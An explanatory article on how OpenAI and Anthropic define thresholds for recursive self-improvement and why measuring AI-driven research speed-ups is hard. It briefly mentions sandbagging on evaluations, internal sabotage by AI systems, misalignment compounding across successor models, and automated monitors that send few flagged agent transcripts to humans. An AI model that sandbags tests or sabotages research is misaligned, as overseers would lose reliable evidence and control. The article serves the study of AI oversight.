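# How to define a threshold for recursive self-improvement in AI, and why a threshold recognised only afterwards comes too late

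## What is a recursive self-improvement threshold, and what is it meant to do?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do more of the work on the next ones. In the strict sense, they do this without human involvement. A recursive self-improvement threshold is a level of this activity, or of its effect on the pace of progress, at which an AI developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. It is one kind of capability threshold. Others cover dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that prominent AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have largely defined these thresholds themselves.

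### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, suggested that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its usual form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner (2026), *What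 "RSI" means*).

It is hard to dispute that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, because this follows from the definition. The explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next too much harder to find, and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, hold the process up. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) states a condition. Reporting on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, it describes a path on which AI takes over a growing share of AI research and development (R&D) until it does all of it, and capabilities then expand rapidly if no lasting bottleneck appears.

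Their version also starts earlier than Good's, because the loop can begin while AI is still worse than its developers at much of the work. There may be no single event to wait for, such as switching on an ultraintelligent machine, so somebody has to choose a point along the way and say in advance what will happen when AI reaches it.

### Three things under one name

People now use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to describe quite different situations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company is not there yet. OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At an October 2026 event of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer was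 in a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls that the group soon had to ask what the term covered. One question was whether it counts as RSI if humans still do some of the steps while AI greatly speeds up the rest, which he thinks is already happening. Another was whether it counts if AI does all the work and humans only supply hardware or approve each step.

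A scale from the research organisation Epoch AI helps to keep these cases apart. It runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj (2026), in *AI is now building AI*, explains the levels as Anthropic uses them:

- **Assisted research.** At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- **Supervised research.** At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a human supervises.
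- **Autonomous research.** At AL5, no human is in the loop. The AI would find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution and deploy it, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes the level.

Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company derived these shares from internal records such as Slack messages, so they are estimates of how people and models divide the work, not measures of how fast it goes.

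A threshold set at AL5, where AI does research autonomously, would not register acceleration that happens while humans still direct the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised a similar objection in its review of the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, writing that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation (METR, 2026). METR's later investigation of Anthropic found such a case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that progress was about twice as fast as before, that most of the acceleration was due to AI, and that human researchers were still in control, largely using the models as research assistants.

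An AI system can also build another one autonomously without creating danger. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that trained it, so no safeguards were needed.

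Some observers doubt that the loop will ever close. Toner and colleagues report that some people see the use of AI tools in research as mundane, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains lie mostly in tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. They handled the engineering but failed to notice when an approach had reached a dead end. These are good reasons to doubt a forecast of explosion. They are weaker reasons to reject a threshold, because a threshold on measured speed will never be crossed if the sceptics are right. They are also a reason not to use a threshold that relies only on tests with checkable answers.

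### The if-then rule

A capability threshold is a promise to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of capability. It also needs a test that shows whether the model has reached that level. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that substantially helps untrained people make a known pathogen until the model has better filters. The test might compare two groups of novices, one with the model and one without. Without a test, nobody can tell whether the model has reached the level. If the level is vague, the developer can decide afterwards what should have counted, and if there is no safeguard, the developer doesn't have to do anything differently when the model reaches the level.

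A threshold is appealing because people who disagree about when or whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Similarly, Anthropic believes a coordinated pause in AI development must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

This logic was easiest to apply to biological and cyber weapons. The main worry there is that someone outside the company will misuse a model, so testing before release is usually early enough, unless the model is stolen first. With AI research, the risk comes from the developer's own use of the model during development. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI R&D before releasing them. The acceleration that METR studied came from unreleased models whose training runs had ended between July and October 2026, so a developer that tested for research acceleration only at release would have tested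 none of them.

Outsiders see even less. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world. Giving outsiders access helps only in part. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative.

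The quantity to be measured differs as well. Help with a pathogen is a skill, and an evaluator can test one model for it against a fixed bar. A research speed-up is a ratio of rates:

research speed-up = current rate of AI progress ÷ baseline rate

A value of 2x means two years of baseline progress in one year. An evaluator needs a unit of progress, a baseline, and at least two measurements taken at different times to calculate it. On an imaginary index, the best models might have gained 12 points a year in the baseline period and now gain 24. The difference is clear after a full year. After one month, the models have gained two points instead of the usual one, and a single unusually good model could account for that. The speed-up also describes a company's progress over a period of time, whereas a skill is a property of a model. The same model may speed up research a lot in a laboratory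 with plenty of computing power for experiments, but only a little in one without it.

Developers have defined some thresholds as a skill that a model has and others as a rate, which is closer to the harm.

### Why speed is a risk in itself

Faster AI progress is not harmful in itself and would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but most protections against dangerous AI would not speed up with it. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the pace of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

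Recursive self-improvement may produce other dangerous capabilities before anyone has tested for them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that if AI abilities in weapon development and cyberattacks improve faster, governments may not recognise the threat in time to take defensive measures. The 2023 version of OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), similarly warned that a "concentrated burst of capability gains" could outrun people's ability to anticipate and react. A self-improvement threshold therefore protects all the other thresholds, because they depend on timely tests. For example, a yearly test for a biological-weapons threshold is adequate when models change slowly but nearly useless when several generations pass between tests.

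Developers also get less time to check each model. If a round of safety testing takes six weeks, a company at the baseline rate makes six weeks of progress while the test runs. At a speed-up of 4x it makes 24 weeks of baseline progress, so by the time the results arrive, its newest models are well ahead of the one tested. AI will probably speed up some of the testing too, but legislatures, courts and outside reviewers will not move four times faster because a laboratory does, and safety research competes with other research for the same machines. Raj reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, though the company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort.

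Finally, the people in charge may lose track of the research. Toner and colleagues expect a more automated process to leave fewer outputs that humans can read, and less time to read them. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and of the roughly 100,000 transcripts a week that the monitoring system flagged for further review, about 50 reached a human. This isn't evidence that anything went wrong, since automated monitors may well catch what matters, but people already rely on those monitors for almost all of the flagged transcripts.

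Formal approval is a weak remedy for this. Conitzer compares the overseer to a judge in a bail hearing who learns that an opaque AI tool has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asks whether the judge will ever rule against the tool. An overseer who must approve a successor model on its predecessor's advice is in a worse position. Anthropic raises the possibility that the occasional misalignment of today's models (their pursuit of goals nobody intended) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Loss of oversight depends partly on how much of the work AI does, and would be a concern even if AI development did not speed up. Faster development makes it worse by leaving people no time to catch up.

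### Smoke alarms and damage reports

Because the danger comes from how fast AI improves, the timing of the evidence matters as much as its quality. A house fire can illustrate the terms.

A leading indicator changes before a loss occurs, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. In a kitchen fire, smoke is a leading indicator because it sets off the alarm while the damage is still slight, whereas the burnt floor area in the insurer's report is a lagging indicator. In AI research, the share of tasks that AI leads can rise before any better model exists, so it is a candidate for a leading indicator. Benchmark scores lag because developers must train a model before they can score it.

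A retroactive threshold is one that people can declare crossed only from evidence gathered after the crossing. An example is a household's rule to "call the fire brigade when a damage report shows that a room has burnt out". The rule has a clear level, a sound test and a sensible response, but it is useless for saving the house. The recognition lag is the time between the loss of the room and the report a week later. The safeguard lead time is the time the brigade needs to arrive after the call or, for an AI developer, the time needed to put the required safeguards in place once the decision is made. These delays add up, so even a nearby brigade would arrive too late if the household called it a week after the fire.

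Developers still have a reason to prefer a threshold that can be recognised only after it has been crossed. Early signs can be false alarms, so a company that acts on them will sometimes pay for strong, expensive safeguards and slow its own work unnecessarily.

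## How have AI developers worded their thresholds?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic has reworded its own four times since October 2024. The wordings require speed-ups of different sizes and measure them against different periods. They also differ in whether they concern what a model could do, what AI has already caused, or what the developer expects to happen. This difference largely determines how early anyone can tell that AI has reached the threshold.

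### OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher, then a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had previously treated self-improvement as part of a broader category, model autonomy, which also included a model's ability to survive and copy itself. It made self-improvement a separate category because AI capabilities might accelerate rapidly in a way that is hard to track.

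Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. For example, if a researcher could run two experiments a week in 2024 and would have run three with a good engineer's help, a model that lets her run three meets the description, provided it helps her colleagues as much. This is a productivity uplift rather than a research speed-up, because the extra experiments may add little to the pace of AI progress if they have to wait for computing power. Since the comparison is always with 2024, the threshold doesn't rise as researchers get used to better tools.

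OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a model capable of recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI R&D. A model can meet the threshold by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI labels a leading indicator, or by speeding up AI progress, which it labels a lagging indicator. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company must be able to sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

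OpenAI must strengthen its security at the High threshold and, at Critical, halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. High is mainly a milestone for preparation, because OpenAI expects Critical to require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and wants to have made significant progress on them by then.

The two indicators in OpenAI's definition of Critical could be met at different levels of automation. Fully automated R&D leaves no research for people to do, but a company might cut a model generation to four weeks while people still direct the work. The speed-up alone meets the literal definition, because OpenAI joined the indicators with "or". However, a developer that wanted to avoid a halt could point to the words "fully automated" and argue that it had not reached Critical.

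The framework also requires the model to be "causing" the improvement, which in principle excludes cases where model generations get shorter for reasons unrelated to AI taking over research. In the same document, OpenAI explains that it can develop and release better models more often than before because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training. But OpenAI gave no method for separating such cases from improvements the model caused.

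Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be in force. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to change the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, and it used the same levels in November.

OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, fell short of High in all three categories. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, assessed alongside it, does not. OpenAI called Astra the first model at that level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier.

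### Anthropic: five wordings in 21 months

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. It covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or that could bring about effective scaling of about 1000x in a year. Effective scaling multiplies growth in computing power by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both gives 9x. Because growth multiplies from year to year, 1000x can be a smaller acceleration than it sounds. If the baseline were about 32x a year, two years of progress would come to 32 × 32, or roughly 1000x, and a company that achieved this in one year would only have doubled its rate of progress.

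In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. AI R&D-4 was the ability to automate entry-level research, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling. That May, Anthropic explained that its main concern about AI R&D-4 was sabotage by AI systems working inside the company. The dramatic acceleration at AI R&D-5 could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. The split also made Anthropic's levels similar to OpenAI's, with a lower level for a modest ability that a model would probably reach first and a higher level for a large effect on progress.

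In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher as a benchmark and introduced a wider category, automated R&D in key domains, which includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D, because it is easier to assess and because faster AI progress could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. The company would treat the threshold as reached once it determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

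This threshold was short and easy to understand, with a stated factor and a fixed baseline. But the word "could" made it hard to test. Evaluators can check whether a model could write a training script by asking it to write one, but they can't run two years of AI research as a test. Anthropic would have had to infer the answer from smaller tasks, staff opinions or the company's recent progress.

Five weeks later, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this wording with two routes to the threshold. Anthropic described most of the version's changes as clarifications and some as substantive.

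The substitution route tests whether Anthropic's models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In 2024, being able to do one entry-level job was enough. Under the new wording, a model that could replace nine tenths of the staff would not qualify, even though the company would by then depend on AI for most of its research.

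The acceleration route concerns the pace of progress and has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
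- If the trend continues, it could lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic also defined "double the rate of progress" as two years of baseline progress in one year. On a baseline of 9x effective scaling a year, that means 81x, not 18x. The company distinguished this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its results. An AI model that met OpenAI's High level might therefore be far from meeting Anthropic's threshold.

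Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps both routes but makes the acceleration route stricter. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate, measured over at least three model generations, that Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly. Continued progress must also seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

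The second baseline can change whether the condition on speed is met. Suppose that before AI tools mattered, the best models gained at most 10 points a year on some index. Computing power then becomes scarce, and the yearly gain would fall to 5 points without AI tools but stays at 10 with them. That gain meets the condition under the April wording, because it is double the 5 points expected without AI. The July wording would require 20 points, double the earlier maximum.

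Anthropic changed the text because of cases like this one. It argued that if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". That position is consistent, but it means the threshold is not met in the example, even though AI is responsible for half of all progress. If new data centres then relieve the shortage and AI still doubles the pace, progress jumps from 10 points a year to 20 with no earlier sign on the index.

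Since 2024, Anthropic has consistently expanded the ability it tests for, from one junior job to the work of its entire research staff. The other changes are attempts to fix real faults. Anthropic published its reasons for the July change and also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has levels for machine-learning research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its third version that September, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026.

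### The wordings side by side

The table lists the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds. Wording that Anthropic kept from one version to the next appears in only one row.

| Threshold | Quantity measured | Factor | Baseline | Duration | Attribution to AI | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Researchers' productivity | Help worth one mid-career engineer each | The same researchers in 2024 | None stated | Counts only the model's effect | Present effect |
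| OpenAI, Critical: agent | Skill as a research scientist | Superhuman | Human scientists | None stated | Not needed | Could |
| OpenAI, Critical: speed-up | Time per model generation | 5x | 2024 | Several months | The model must cause it | Has caused |
| Anthropic, 2024–25: researcher | Work of an entry-level researcher | All of it | A human in the job | None stated | Not needed | Could |
| Anthropic, 2024–25: scaling | Effective scaling | About 1000x | Past scaling | One year | AI must be able to cause it | Could |
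| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI progress | 2x | 2018–2024 | One year | The model must be able to cause it | Could |
| Anthropic, April 2026: acceleration | Progress in overall capabilities | 2x | Expected rate without AI | None stated | Plausibly a substantial part | Has observed or expects |
| Anthropic, July 2026: acceleration | Progress in overall capabilities | 2x | Expected rate without AI, and fastest extended rate before it | None for the speed-up; three generations for the past rate | Plausibly a substantial part | Has observed or expects |
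| Anthropic, July 2026: substitution | Work of all research staff | All of it, at a cost within a factor of 5 | Anthropic's research staff | None stated | Not needed | Could |

The factors of two and five are not directly comparable. OpenAI measures its fivefold speed-up against the time between model generations in 2024, while Anthropic compares overall progress with an estimate of progress without AI. If both used a similar baseline, a company would still reach Anthropic's figure long before OpenAI's.

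### Could, has caused, expects

A developer can test what a model could do before the model has done any research. OpenAI benefited from this in 2026 with its cybersecurity threshold, whose Critical level concerns an ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI says it concluded on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have this ability, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. On 1 September it announced that it believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI could act on its suspicion more than three weeks before that announcement because the threshold did not require it to wait for an attack.

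In AI research, ability leads less directly to danger, since a company short of computing power may gain little speed from a very able model. Tests can also miss a danger. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than under real conditions, among the abilities it is studying. It plans to correct for this with better testing methods or a cautious upper estimate.

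A bigger problem is that AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. If AI doubled a company's pace of progress while human researchers remained in control, neither part of OpenAI's Critical level would apply, because there would be no superhuman agent and the speed-up would be well short of fivefold. If AI takes over research gradually, a superhuman research scientist could arrive before full automation but after much of the acceleration has happened.

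The evidence is much stronger when a threshold concerns what AI has already caused. The measured pace of progress reflects both how well test results carry over to real work and whether computing power is the bottleneck, so neither has to be estimated separately. But such a threshold can only be recognised afterwards, because nobody can establish that a company has sustained a speed-up for several months until those months have passed.

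OpenAI joins its two indicators with "or", so the company reaches Critical when either one is met. The lagging indicator, a fivefold speed-up, therefore does no harm as long as the leading one works, and it can even catch an acceleration that tests of ability missed. But OpenAI did not define the leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The phrase might mean better than an average scientist or better than the best one, and better at finishing a given project or at choosing which projects are worth doing. While people inside the company argue about this, the fivefold speed-up would be the only numerical indicator.

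Anthropic's "observe or expect" is the most promising of these wordings on timing, because it lets the company declare the threshold crossed before the pace of progress has doubled. For example, if the next model did far better on research tasks while AI led a growing share of the work, managers who expected the pace to double within months could act at once.

However, the wording does not limit how far in the future the expected speedup can be. Many people in AI companies expect AI to double the pace of research eventually, and if any such expectation counted, the threshold would have been meaningless from the start. Somebody has to choose a horizon, and choosing three months rather than two years could change whether the threshold is met. Outsiders also have no way to check an expectation when the company forms it. If managers sincerely expect progress to reach 1.8x and it reaches 2.5x,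 they have broken no rule, but they recognise only afterwards that progress has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's baseline also depends on an expectation, since nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Under the April 2026 version, the company could in principle have compared one estimate with another. The historical rate it added in July made the threshold harder to reach. It also made the threshold somewhat easier for outsiders to verify, because past models and their scores exist.

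OpenAI defines its High level by a model's effect on researchers, which suggests that someone should observe them at work. But the section headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) refer to evaluations "used to assess" High self-improvement capabilities, so the company relies at least partly on tests to establish whether a model has reached the level. Tests can give an earlier answer, but using them again raises the question of whether their results predict the effect on real work.

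### Can anyone measure these things?

OpenAI tracks a risk category only if it can build or adopt evaluations of abilities that closely follow the potential for harm. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold cannot be measured, because OpenAI defined neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months" and gave no way to tell whether two steps from one model to the next are equivalent.

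The wording supports the criticism. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, but evaluators can't tell from it how to classify a new model that improves as much as o3 did in mathematics and hardly at all in coding. Two honest evaluators could disagree on whether the same releases amount to a generation. They could also disagree on whether three months of such releases are enough or whether the company has to wait for six.

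In the headings of the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI lists evaluations for both High and Critical for biological capabilities, and evaluations that inform the Critical assessment for cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it lists only evaluations for High and "additional informational assessments". Some of those assessments may bear on Critical, but OpenAI has no heading for a test of Critical, the level at which it has promised to stop development.

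Anthropic's acceleration route is more exact about what doubling means but leaves the most important judgements open. "Aggregate capabilities" could refer to several different indices, and "plausible" and "substantially" do not specify how much of a speed-up must come from AI. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in advance, in much detail, which evaluations will determine whether AI has passed its thresholds.

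When measurement is this uncertain, the burden of proof can matter more than the number in the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic required an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. Since 2026 it has considered the automated R&D threshold met if it determines that AI has reached it. If the evidence about a model were evenly balanced, the 2024 rule, read literally, would not have allowed Anthropic to treat the model as safely below the threshold. Under the 2026 wording, the threshold would count as unmet until Anthropic determined that the model had reached it.

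Anthropic says in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 of its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The automated entry-level researcher was one such threshold. An evaluator can give a model a junior researcher's tasks and compare the results with a person's, which is far simpler than estimating how fast a whole company would have progressed without AI.

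In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI has since proposed a series of capability thresholds based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. Developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before a model passes each threshold. Perplexity is even easier to measure, because a developer can calculate it for any language model without waiting months for a trend. But it does not measure research speed, and two companies whose models have the same score could progress at very different rates if they use those models differently.

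## Which speed-up should be measured, and against what baseline?

A claim that AI makes research three times faster could refer to a single task, one person's work, a whole company's research or the company's output of finished models. The speed-up can differ severalfold between these, so a threshold of 2x or 5x means little until the developer says which one it means.

- Speed on a task compares how long a piece of work takes with and without AI. An engineer who used to need ten hours for a data-processing script and now needs one is ten times faster at writing it.
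- Productivity uplift is how much more a researcher gets done with AI help than without it. The engineer also plans experiments, reads results and talks to colleagues. If AI doesn't help with those, her uplift is well below 10x.
- The company's research speed-up depends on the computing power available for experiments as well as on people.
- The rate at which finished models improve is the part outsiders can see. It lags behind the research, and it also rises when a company simply trains its next model on more chips.

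Productivity uplift is hard to define. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in a poll in early 2026, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one possible exact meaning for that figure. On this reading, Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour. The number of chips stays the same in this comparison, so even a true fourfold uplift for researchers need not mean a fourfold uplift for the company.

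### From a faster task to a faster company

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, covers the step from tasks to people:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. If AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6x. A 50-hour workload shrinks to 14 hours, 10 of which are work that AI doesn't speed up. Even if AI did its part instantly, the researcher would be only 5x faster.

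The same arithmetic applies inside a training run. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had made an important low-level routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1% (METR, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). The routine must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

For the step from people to the company, economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. A simple one treats labour and computing power as equally important:

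progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If labour increases fourfold while compute stays fixed, progress is only 4^0.5, or 2, times as fast, because researchers with four times as many ideas still have to test them on the same machines. If compute also grew fourfold, progress would be four times as fast.

When the two steps are combined, a tool that makes 80% of the work ten times faster would raise the company's pace of research by a factor of 3.6^0.5, or about 1.9x. Its engineers could truthfully report 10x and its researchers 3.6x while the company was still short of a 2x threshold. But the exponents are assumptions. With an exponent of 0.7 for labour, the result would be 2.4x, and with 0.3 it would be 1.5x. A developer that measures only productivity uplift therefore has to guess this exponent to estimate its pace of research.

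### How people use the time they save

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they shift towards tasks that AI has made faster. METR (2026) shows that measures of productivity uplift then give three different figures. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, one hour each. If AI halves the time for a code change and she still divides her day evenly between the two, she finishes four documents and eight code changes.

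Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x on old tasks. Her new workload takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 1.5x on new tasks. The uplift in value lies between the two. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41x. The gaps between these measures widen as AI improves. In METR's more extreme example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one with it, and the uplift is 1.67x for old tasks, 2.24x for value and 3x for new tasks.

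Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out this ordering for anyone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. Amdahl's law gives the uplift on old tasks, which is the lowest of the three. In the earlier case, with a similar value function that gives the accelerated work a weight of 0.8, the uplift is 3.6x on old tasks, 6.3x in value and 8.2x on new tasks. Measured by value, the company's uplift would be 2.5x rather than 1.9x, so it would cross a 2x threshold with the same tool and staff.

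Value is the figure that matters for research, but people tend to report how fast they now do their new tasks. METR calls some of these "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them easy. The share of code that AI writes is a similarly flawed measure. A reader of Redwood Research's blog questioned its guess that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. The guess was based on how easy AI makes it to produce a lot of low-value code. The reader replied that good organisations hold developers responsible for the quality of the code they add to the shared codebase.

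### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has since reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this probably implies a productivity uplift above 2x, although some of his colleagues disagree.

His simplest model multiplies code and other research work, each raised to a power equal to its share of working time before AI. If code output grows by a factor M, coding used to take up a share β of the time, and AI helps with nothing else, then

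productivity uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

This model makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can replace other research work. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is low if code is nearly useless without more planning and analysis, and high if code can stand in for them. Kwa tried a range of values and found that the uplift hardly changes:

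| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Productivity uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

At a low elasticity, researchers move their time away from coding, so only a very large coding speed-up could have produced eight times as much code, and it would have freed up many hours for other work. A much smaller speed-up is enough at a high elasticity, because researchers then code almost all day. These effects nearly cancel when M, the multiple of code produced, is 8. To a first approximation, the elasticity affects the result through the term −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², about 7.4, and only 0.08 when M is 8. The result is therefore robust partly by luck, since at M = 20 the term would be about 1.5 and the answer would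 depend heavily on an elasticity that nobody knows.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift would be the cube root of 8, or 2x.

The eight might also be too high, because AI could write more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. Kwa combines this figure with a version of his model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, and gets an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. However, he doubts that longer code explains most of the growth. Output per person had reached 2.5 times the baseline by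 late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times within two quarters.

Researchers may also produce code that barely matters. At METR, people have had AI build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo all the statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa's model partly allows for this by valuing each extra line less than the one before, but it assumes that people choose their work sensibly, though some may code more because coding with AI is fun. His colleague Nate Rush points out that the effects of these objections combine. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is worth very little, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and the simple model then gives an uplift of about 1.6x.

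Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. It could be too low, because he assumes AI gives no help outside coding, and a speed-up of just 1.3x on other work would raise the 2.83x estimate to 3.22x. The number of lines merged is therefore decent evidence of a substantial uplift, but not enough to determine whether it is 1.6x or 3.2x.

Even a firm answer would describe researchers' productivity, not the company's pace of progress. Kwa uses exponents suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these exponents, a 2.83x uplift in researcher productivity speeds up research by 1.77x, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5x. Anthropic could therefore say in April 2026 that it was well short of doubling its pace of progress even if its researchers were already more than twice as productive.

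### What developers believe and what the clock shows

Asking researchers how much AI helps them would be much easier than measuring it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether developers can accurately judge how much it helps. In this METR trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. After the developers had defined each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it.

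The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

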